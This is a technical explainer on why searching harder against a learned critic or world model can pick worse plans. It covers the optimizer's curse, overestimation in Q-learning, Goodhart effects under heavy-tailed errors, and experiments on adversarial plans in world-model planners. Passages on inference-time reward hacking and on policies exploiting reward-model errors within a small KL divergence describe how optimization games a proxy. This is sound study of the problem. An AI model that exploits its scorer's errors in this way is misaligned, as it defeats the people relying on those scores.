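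Even unbiased scores need correcting. "Unbiased" means that, for a plan with a given true value, the score averaged over the critic's errors equals that value. The planner, however, has to estimate the true value from the score. Plans worth exactly 0 score 0 on average, but plans that score 4.6 are worth 2.3 on average. The corrected score is the average true value given the score. It stays correct after selection because the scores determine which plan the planner chooses, so $\hat v_k$ is still the average true value of the chosen plan given all the scores.

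If every plan has the same prior and the same noise, the correction doesn't change which plan the robot chooses. It applies the same increasing function to every score, so the best-scored plan still has the highest score.

The correction can change which plan is chosen when the critic's noise differs between plans. Suppose plan A follows a route that appears often in the critic's training data, and plan B takes a shortcut that the data barely cover. Both have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The critic's error variance is 0.25 for A and 4 for B.

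| | Score | Error variance | Fraction kept | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Plan B | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

B has the higher raw score, but A has the higher expected value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that, on average, choosing by corrected scores gives a true value at least as high as choosing by raw scores. This is because the corrected score is the plan's expected value given everything the planner knows, so no other rule based on the same information can do better on average.

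All of this assumes the prior and the error variances are right. Suppose a designer sets the prior variance to 4 when it is really 1. With an error variance of 1, the formula keeps 80 percent of the score instead of 50, so a score of 4.6 becomes 3.7, which is still 1.4 too high on average. A nearly flat prior removes almost none of the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors will usually be too flat because they reflect ignorance.

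The scores can help set the prior, and Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model that shrinks each estimate partly towards the average of all the estimates. But the variance of the scores is the sum of the variance in the plans' true values and the variance of the critic's errors. A variance of 2 could come from plans that differ in quality and a fairly noisy critic, or from nearly identical plans and a very noisy critic. Distinguishing these cases requires carrying out some of the plans or finding another source of information about the errors.

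Mistakes in the error variances can be worse than a poor prior, because they affect which plan scores highest. If the designer gives plan B an error variance of 0.25 instead of 4, its corrected score is 2.4 and it beats plan A again. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but one reader objected that the adjusted estimates have the same problem as the originals. The objection fails if the model of the errors is correct, but it is a serious one if that model is learned, because a planner that maximizes corrected scores will favour plans for which the model understates the critic's error. These are likely to be unfamiliar plans, for which the designer has the least data on the critic's errors.

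### The same bias during training

So far the critic's errors were unbiased before the planner made its choice. Some training methods build the optimizer's curse into the critic itself. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Its critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the method moves the estimate towards the target

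$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum is supposed to be the value of the best next action. But it is the largest of several noisy estimates, so on average it is too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for $n$ equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The target is too high by

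$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions, that is two thirds of $\varepsilon$, slightly reduced by the discount. The bias is smaller if one action is clearly better than the others. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in robot navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

The bias can accumulate because the inflated target becomes part of the next estimate. Suppose errors of up to 0.1 occur in every state, there are five equally good actions, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each maximum adds about 0.067 to the existing bias. The total bias $B$ settles where $B = 0.99\,(B + 0.067)$, which gives 6.6. In their experiments with a simulated robot, Thrun and Schwartz found that one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. Even with the method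 that worked best, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates the problem with roulette. A player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. It overrated the bets almost equally but valued walking away correctly at zero, so walking away looked like the worst choice. Lowering the learning rate more slowly reduced the bets' values to about $9.60, which would still keep the player betting.

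Van Hasselt's solution, the double estimator, trains two critics on separate data. One critic chooses the best-looking action, and the other estimates its value. Because the second critic's errors didn't affect the choice, its estimate is right on average for the chosen action. That estimate tends to fall below the best action's value, though, because the first critic sometimes chooses a worse action. In Smith and Winkler's example, the true values are −1, 0 and 1, so the correct answer is 1. The highest single estimate averages 1.22, while a double estimate with the same noise would average 0.68. In the roulette game, where nearly all the bets are equally good, van Hasselt found no significant underestimation, and the double version approached the correct values much faster.

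Errors in the critic can cause this bias whether they come from chance, too little data or a network that is too simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if several actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them sum to zero without all being zero, the highest estimate is always too high, because at least one error must be positive. They also examined DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games with Q-learning and a deep network. It consistently overestimated the values of its actions, sometimes vastly, and in two games with extreme overestimates its scores dropped when the overestimates began. Using separate networks to choose and to evaluate actions made the estimates more accurate and raised the scores in several games.

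More data reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound for a simple problem with $k$ actions, $n$ rounds of learning and rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. The overestimate is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

Some critics learn differently. LeCun's simple training target is a recorded cost rather than a maximum or minimum over estimates, so it does not introduce this particular bias. Qu and colleagues train their driving critic on the value estimates of an expert driving program. They keep the critic fixed while the car learns from its own driving, because if they trained it on the planner's returns, its own errors would affect its training. But the planner still compares 135 candidate plans in each of two rounds every time it chooses an action, so it can overestimate the plan it picks.

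## When does more search make the chosen plan worse?

When the critic's errors were normally distributed, a wider search inflated the winning plan's score but still found better plans. With other patterns of error, a wider search leads to worse plans, even when the critic is more accurate on average.

### Rare large errors

Suppose a critic scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right, and the true values of those plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other one is a trap, worth −10 but scored at +5. For a legged robot, the trap might be a leap that the critic scores as if the robot would land cleanly, but that actually breaks a leg.

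Only about one correctly scored plan in 3.5 million scores above 5, so the planner almost always chooses a trap if it samples one. The chance that $n$ plans include no trap is $0.999^n$. If $M_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the chosen plan's true value is on average

$$0.999^n M_n - 10\,(1 - 0.999^n).$$

| Plans tried | Chance of at least one trap | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
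|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 3% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | −10.0 |

The maximum $M_n$ grows more and more slowly, while the chance of a trap at first grows almost in proportion to $n$. The true value therefore peaks at about 35 plans. At about 250, the planner does no better than picking a plan at random. The score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

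This critic is excellent by the usual measures. Its average error is 0.015, and its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. The critic with normal errors had a correlation of only 0.71, yet its planner still gained from trying a million plans. Bakshi and Bose's link between correlation and gain does not apply here, because this planner chooses the plan with the highest score and gives the others no weight.

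Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which property of the critic matters instead. They study language models that write $N$ answers and return the one that a learned reward model scores highest, but the mathematics is the same for a planner that samples $N$ plans independently and takes the best. Rank all possible plans by score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of plans that score higher than a fraction $u$ of the others. The chance that all $N$ sampled plans rank below $u$ is $u^N$, so the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. The average true value of the chosen plan is then

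$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, the weight in this integral moves towards the top ranks. With 64 plans, about half of it lies in the top 1 percent. In the trap example, $Q$ climbs to about 3 and then drops to −10 in the top thousandth of ranks. This drop hardly affects a search over ten plans but dominates a search over a thousand. If true values lie within a fixed range, a defect in the top fraction $\delta$ of the scores changes $V_N$ by at most $N\delta$ times that range, so a designer who tested the planner with small searches would probably miss such a defect.

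Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the search budget beyond which the true value falls the "hacking threshold". The true value can change direction more than once as the search widens, although they conclude that it can do so only once. For example, if bad plans filled the top 1 percent of scores, except for excellent plans in the top 0.001 percent, the true value would rise at first, collapse when the search reached a thousand plans and recover when it reached a million.

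### Heavy-tailed errors

A critic's errors can also come in all sizes, with the largest ones rare but not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, however small. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors and some further assumptions,

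$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

As the threshold $t$ keeps rising, the plans that score above it end up no better on average than random ones. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem assumes that the errors are independent of the true values and that the true values have a finite mean. The errors must also be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent subexponential errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Very high true values $V$ must also be much rarer than equally large errors $X$. Formally, $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ must go to zero as $t$ grows, for some $p$ above 1.

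Suppose a plan worth 1 and a plan worth 0 both have a score of $s$. The critic's error is $s-1$ for the first and $s$ for the second. A high score is good evidence that a plan is the better one only if an error of $s-1$ is much more likely than an error of $s$, which depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Distribution of errors | How much more likely at a score of 10 | How much more likely at a score of 100 | True value as the search widens |
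|---|---:|---:|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 times | about $10^{43}$ times | approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | levels off above the average |
| Power law, density proportional to $1/x^4$ | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | returns to the average |

With normal errors, the higher a plan's score, the stronger the evidence that the plan is good. With a power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the plan's quality. Gui and colleagues prove the outcomes in the last column for independent errors and true values within a fixed range. Under the power law, if some moderate amount of search beats a random choice, the chosen plan's true value still rises at first, so there is a best number of plans to try.

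Heavy tails alone bring the true value back to the average, not below it. The terminology for this is inconsistent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "weak" when optimization becomes useless, "strong" when it lowers the true value, and "catastrophic" only when the true value falls without limit. By these definitions, the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* counts as "weak".

As a safeguard, developers training a language model commonly penalize it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old. In their main theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A model that behaves as before 999 times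 in 1,000, and otherwise chooses something that scores above 10,000, raises its average score by at least 10. Its divergence is only about 0.02, because the change affects so few choices. If the high scores come from errors, its true value hardly improves. The theorem does not require the errors to be independent of the true values.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter penalty, the Rényi divergence, which increases more sharply when a rare choice becomes much more likely. They prove that it limits the average score even under a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. For those distributions, they also show that choosing the best of $n$ samples raises the score at most in proportion to about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. The inflation from a few hundred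 samples is therefore bounded. But these bounds apply only to the score, and a plan with a modest score can still be bad.

It is unclear how often learned critics have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Other researchers had nevertheless seen true quality fall as optimization increased. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because real errors are not independent of true values.

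### Errors that are larger on bad plans

If the errors depend on the true values, even normally distributed errors can make the planner do worse than chance. Gui and colleagues let the spread of the errors vary with the plan's true value. As the number of plans grows, the chosen plan's true value approaches that of the plans with the widest errors, even if those are the worst plans available. For a plan of value $v$ and error spread $\sigma$, the density at a score $s$ is proportional to $e^{-(s-v)^2/2\sigma^2}/\sigma$. At very high scores, a slightly larger $\sigma$ raises this density far more than a higher $v$ does. In one simulation where more search made the chosen plan worse, the critic's rank accuracy was 83 percent.

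A critic that learned mostly from competent behaviour may well have errors like these, because its training data contain few bad plans.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline begins when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly $n^\star$ answers, where

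$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, $n^\star$ is about 260. Lowering the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.2 raises it to about 270,000. The formula is only a first approximation, and it gives the crossover rather than the best number of answers. But it suggests that a designer would need to measure the critic's errors very precisely to predict a safe search budget.

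### Search that leaves the training data

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its average error on held-out recordings. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low average error guarantees little when the planner searches many plans. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the critic's mean squared error on randomly sampled plans. The largest squared error among $N$ plans cannot exceed the sum of all $N$ squared errors, which averages $N\varepsilon^2$. The critic therefore overrates the chosen plan by at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ on average.

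In the trap example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.225. For ten plans, the bound is 1.5 and the actual average overestimate is 0.15. For a thousand plans, the bound is 15, equal to the critic's error on a trap, and the actual average overestimate is 9.5.

Huang and colleagues bound the planner's loss by two terms, where $N$ is the number of plans tried and $\varepsilon$ is the critic's error. The first shrinks roughly as $1/N$, because a wider search is more likely to include a good plan, and the second grows as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. They also construct cases in which the loss grows about as fast as the second term. Apart from logarithmic factors, the terms balance when $N$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$. By this worst-case standard, trying ten times as many plans requires a critic whose error is about 30 times smaller.

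This reasoning holds only if the engineers measure $\varepsilon$ on the same kinds of plans that the planner samples. The cross-entropy method shifts its sampling towards high scores after every round, and gradient planning changes the actions directly, so both can reach situations that the training data do not contain. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, traced this in Push-T, a task where a planner pushes a block into position. As the cross-entropy method refined a plan, the plan's predicted cost fell from the expert's 4.75 to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's.

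You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, replace the average error with the largest error among the plans considered. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted cost of plan $u$ and $D(u)$ its true cost. The planner chooses $\hat u$, which has the lowest predicted cost, and $u^\star$ has the lowest true cost. If $g$ is the largest gap between $\hat D$ and $D$ for any plan considered, then

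$$D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g \le \hat D(u^\star) + g \le D(u^\star) + 2g.$$

The outer steps use the definition of $g$, and the middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat u$. The planner can therefore lose at most $2g$. Adding plans never lowers $g$ and can raise it even if the average error stays the same.

Work by You and colleagues also shows that an average error is still useful if the planner reaches every kind of state at most $w$ times as often as the training data do. The critic's mean squared error on the planner's states is then at most $w$ times its error on those data. But if the planner reaches states that the data lack, the critic's error there can be arbitrarily large even when its error on the data is zero.

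Their experiments support this, though with only three training runs per setting. On Push-T, three models whose prediction errors varied by only about 8 percent succeeded in 78, 84 and 92 percent of trials. Across all runs, the rank correlation between success and validation loss was 0.024, compared with 0.62 between success and a measure of accuracy on states the planner could reach. Choosing models by this accuracy measure worked no better than choosing them by success rate.

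The largest gap limits the planner's loss in the worst case, but the loss is often smaller because, by Qu and colleagues' result, only the errors on the chosen plan and the best plan matter. "Hole" is You and colleagues' term for a bad plan with a low estimated cost, and they say that only underestimated costs do harm. But their own inequality also includes the error on the best plan, and if the planner overestimates that plan's cost, it may choose a worse one.

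### More plans or longer plans?

An engineer can spend extra computation on trying more plans or on simulating each plan further ahead. Trying more plans leaves the critic's weight in the score unchanged and makes the planner more likely to find a plan that the critic overrates. Simulating further ahead reduces the critic's weight.

Suppose the critic causes all of the trap's 15-point overestimate, with a horizon of 5 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Extending the horizon to 200 steps discounts the critic's estimate more heavily. If the world model is exact and the critic's error is just as large after 200 steps, the overestimate falls to about 2 points. The trap then scores about −8, and the planner avoids it even when searching thousands of plans.

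With a learned world model, extra steps also add errors. You et al. describe the accumulated error as a sum in which each step adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. Suppose each new error has size 1. If each step shrinks existing errors by a tenth, the total after 30 steps is at most about 10. If the steps leave existing errors unchanged, the total can reach 30, and if each step magnifies them by a tenth, it can reach 164. A longer horizon also gives the search more actions to adjust, and so more ways to reach a state that the world model gets wrong.

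Searching deeper can make a program choose worse moves even when it knows the rules exactly. Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed *minimax* search, in which a game program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, rates the final positions, and works backwards, assuming each player makes the best move. They studied artificial games in which players take turns splitting a board of randomly marked squares until one remaining square decides the winner. In these games, deeper search led to worse decisions, an effect researchers call *lookahead pathology*.

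Searching deeper can make a program's judgments less accurate even in a simple game. Suppose each player always has two moves, and the program misjudges the winner in 1 percent of the positions it rates, at any depth. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent. To recognize the loss, the program must judge both resulting positions correctly, so it misses about 2 percent of such losses. A won position often has only one winning move, and misjudging that move can make the program miss the win. If 62 percent of positions at every level are wins for the player to move, the overall error rate grows by a factor of about 1.5 for every two moves of lookahead and exceeds 7 percent after ten moves.

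The result depends on the values of neighbouring positions being unrelated. If every won position had two winning moves, the program would miss the win only if it misjudged both. Two moves of lookahead would then cut the error rate from 1 percent to a few hundredths of a percent.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that later studies reached a similar explanation. The pathology is strongest when there are many possible moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the ratings take only a few distinct values. In chess, by contrast, deeper search was a key reason IBM's Deep Blue succeeded, although some parts of the game can show the pathology. Researchers have also found the pathology in single-agent problems, which are closer to those a robot faces.

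Nguyen and Ramanujan tested a tree search that averages the ratings within each branch. They built games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. When every wrong move did so, more search eventually led to worse decisions in every setting they tried, but the effect almost disappeared when only half of the wrong moves did.

They also proved that this search can get worse even if it rates every position perfectly, because of how it combines the ratings. If the search explores all moves almost evenly, it averages over both good and bad replies. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions becomes nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish them.

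### When more search keeps helping

Suppose a planner samples plans independently and picks the one the critic scores highest. Sampling more plans never lowers the average true value of the chosen plan if $Q$ never falls, meaning that the average true value of plans never decreases as their score rises. A badly biased critic can still meet this condition, because only the ranking of the scores matters. Gui and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the critic's errors are independent of the true values and the logarithm of the errors' density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors.

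The condition has to hold for every plan the search proposes, including those it reaches only in later rounds. The search is safer if it stays among plans similar to those in the critic's training data, or if the engineers collect new data on the plans it reaches.

Simulating further ahead helps if the world model's errors grow more slowly than the critic's influence shrinks. This condition is easiest to meet when the rules are known exactly, as in chess. In games, it also helps if neighbouring positions have similar values and the search concentrates on strong moves instead of averaging over all of them.

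Tests can reveal a decline, but they cannot rule one out for searches larger than the test. If a designer carries out 1,000 randomly sampled plans from the trap example, there is a 37 percent chance that none is a trap. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000 plans, or about 3 million if traps occur once in a million plans.

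## What have experiments measured as planners search harder?

A planner normally carries out only its final plan, so a failure doesn't show whether the search had found a better plan earlier and dropped it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, checked this by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search, each time from the same starting point.

### Carrying out the plan after every round

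The main example is Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained image network would compute from future camera frames. Like V-JEPA 2, the planner scores a plan by the distance between the predicted final features and those of a goal picture, without using a critic. In each round, the cross-entropy method samples 300 plans of 25 actions and keeps the best 30.

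Over 148 problems, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds. It fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds, the usual budget, and to 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues also applied the distance formula to the frame the simulator actually reached, and this true cost rose after round 11. Both costs use the same formula and image network, so the gap between them comes from the world model's predictions. The error this planner exploits is therefore mostly in the world model, not in anything like a critic.

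Tian and colleagues carried out 50 of the plans sampled in a single round to see how the search goes wrong. In round 10, on average, 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44 percent, so the planner was selecting mostly for model error.

They define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one round solves. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some use MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which resembles the cross-entropy method but weights sampled plans by their scores.

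| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube (arm moves a cube) | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
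| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

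The rate exaggerates the harm from searching too long, because it compares the final plan with the best of many attempts chosen in hindsight. A planner whose plans succeeded or failed at random from round to round would also have a positive rate. On Wall with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, 122 problems had a successful plan in some round, but no single round solved more than about 83. Stopping every search at the same round, the best one overall, would have solved about 25 more problems than searching to the end. Picking the best round separately for each problem would have solved 64 more. On Cube, the corresponding gains are about 9 and 25.

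The effect of extra search also depends on whether the planner runs more rounds or considers more plans per round. On Wall, doubling the number of rounds lowered success from 39 to 28 percent, while tripling the number of plans per round raised it to 45 percent. On Cube, doubling the rounds left success at 64 percent, and tripling the plans lowered it to 59 percent. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from either kind of extra search on any of the three tasks they tried.

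### Why the model's own predictions do not reveal the bad plans

A designer could use a score to try to detect these plans before the robot acts on them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that an earlier round had solved, measuring how well each score separates later plans that fail from later plans that still succeed. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored slightly below 0.5 on both tasks. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

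These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look like success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are. On Cube, 95 percent of the failing plans did.

The actions distinguish the plans slightly better. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data separated the plans with a score of 0.63. Keeping every sampled action within that range lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube, where only 3 percent of the actions were out of range, the rate stayed at 16 percent. The planner had found sequences of in-range actions whose combined effect the model mispredicts.

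Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so the change in position it predicted for an action was half the true change. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After extra training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate of the cross-entropy method fell from 52 to 5 percent and its success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. The same amount of extra training on the original positions hardly helped.

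The largest decline in the table comes largely from a fixable data error. The model's validation loss was normal, so it did not reveal the error. The error also does not explain the 47 percent rate on Reacher, which involved a different world model.

### When the search is to blame

A long search against a learned model can be harmless. In six of the thirteen combinations, the final plan failed on at most 8 percent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, and on PointMaze it failed on none of 50.

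In a smaller experiment, *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the amount of search at a single planning step. Chen replayed the first ten commands of a Push-T episode, gave the next planning step 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement, and gave every later step 8. Across 16 cases, the number of successes fell from 9 to 8 to 7 as the rounds increased, and the extra rounds never turned a failure into a success. Both losses occurred in the same scene, one of eight. In that scene, with one of the two world models, the plan after 4 rounds had a predicted cost of 19.7 and led to success, while the plan after 12 rounds had a lower predicted cost, 10.3, and led to failure. The experiment shows that more search at one step can turn success into failure, but one affected scene is too few to estimate how often that happens.

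Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, found that some failures blamed on world models come from poor search. They kept three world models, their cost functions and the number of simulated plans fixed, and changed only how the planner samples. These models take actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, actions within a block are similar, with 79 percent of the variation occurring between blocks. The standard cross-entropy planner draws all five actions independently, so their random differences largely cancel out and the planner rarely tries a sustained push in one direction.

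Yin and colleagues changed the planner to draw one action per block and repeat it five times. Over 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61, with improvements in all nine combinations of model and task. Because the second planner avoided these failures with the same model, the researchers attribute at least 55 percent of the original failures to the search, or at least 38 percent after allowing for chance. On Wall, changing the planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing its predictor with a newer model's removed only 2.

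Yin and colleagues count a failure as a search error whenever another planner with the same model would avoid it, even if the first planner chose a plan that the model overrates. The 55 percent of failures in this category therefore did not necessarily all come from searching too little. Holding each action for five steps may help the planner find good plans, but it may also keep the search closer to the training data. With a different search method, which carries out a single sampled plan, holding the actions took the planner further from the training data and lowered success on Push-T. More than a third of the five-step movements fell outside the training range, compared with 0.7 percent under the cross-entropy method.

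Replanning hides many of these failures. On Wall and PointMaze, the standard planner failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan, but in only 33 after its third. Studies that report only final success can therefore miss a high rate of bad individual plans.

### Low prediction error and bad choices

Suppose a world model predicts that a block will end up 5 centimetres to the left of where it really would, whichever plan the robot chooses. This error may be large, but the model may still rank the plans in nearly the right order. Another model's errors might be smaller but vary from plan to plan, so that a bad plan ranks first.

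Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated these two kinds of error. They restored a simulator to the same state 300 times and carried out a different plan each time. If $p_j$ is the predicted latent state after plan $j$, $z_j$ is the latent state computed from what really happened, and $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ are the averages over all $K$ plans, then

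$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p-\bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error shared by all the plans, and the second is the error in the differences between them. Across four world models and four tasks, the shared error was clearly larger in 14 of 16 combinations. Min and colleagues then used the true outcomes to correct one error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking and better top plans than correcting only the shared error, although it left more total error. The reverse was never statistically clear in this test. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, however, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. A shared error in the predicted state can affect the ranking because it can change some plans' distances to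 the goal more than others'.

These simulations can also distinguish a bad prediction from a bad distance formula. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the real physical error when computed from predicted outcomes and 0.98 when computed from actual outcomes, so the formula worked well and the predictions were at fault. On Cube, both correlations were near zero, so even a perfect world model would have left the planner with a score that was a poor guide to success.

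A model's prediction error can fall while its planning gets worse. Without the part of its training that keeps its features spread out, LeWorldModel had a prediction error four orders of magnitude lower, but its planning success fell on every task. Features that barely vary are easy to predict but cannot distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Tian and colleagues found a milder case on TwoRoom, where adjusting a released model cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 but raised the adversarial rate from 7 to 10 percent.

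### Planners with a trained critic

In all the experiments above, a fixed formula measured distance in learned features. Hu and Xu's planner instead uses a critic trained on recorded data to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They compared several ways of using the critic and averaged success over 30 datasets of simulated movement and manipulation.

| How the system chooses its actions | Success rate |
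|---|---:|
| A policy acts without search | 28.0% |
| Cross-entropy search over the actions themselves | 10.0% |
| Cross-entropy search over the policy's random inputs | 40.2% |
| Evolutionary search over the policy's random inputs | 52.1% |

The policy has learned to produce actions like those in the recordings, and a random input determines which one. Searching over these inputs therefore keeps the plans close to the data. Searching over actions without this restriction did much worse than not searching, which Hu and Xu attribute to the planner exploiting false estimates for unfamiliar actions. On the three datasets where they varied the number of search rounds, more rounds generally increased success when the search stayed near the data.

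This is strong evidence that searching against a trained critic can do harm, but it does not isolate the critic's effect. Hu and Xu trained the critic and the world model together, so an error in either one could give a plan a high score. They also did not report results after each round of the free search.

Sommer and Schilling gave the same planners either feature distance or a learned critic. Their critic helped greatly in TwoRoom with LeWorldModel and hurt the cross-entropy method on Reacher. A closer look at Reacher reveals a pattern across search methods. These are the success rates when the arm had to come within 0.05 radians of its target at some point:

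| Search method | LeWorldModel, distance | LeWorldModel, critic | PLDM, distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, 9,000 simulated plans | 80% | 63% | 80% | 56% |
| MPPI, 9,000 simulated plans | 69% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| Gradient, 3,000 simulated plans | 66% | 72% | 66% | 69% |

With feature distance, the cross-entropy method was the best of the three methods for both world models, but with the critic it was the worst. The cross-entropy method may be the strongest optimizer and therefore have found more of the critic's errors. This is only a guess, because Sommer and Schilling used fixed search budgets and did not compare the critic's estimates with the results of the chosen plans. On Cube, however, the critic helped the cross-entropy method in all four settings, and this method was the best of the three with the critic in each.

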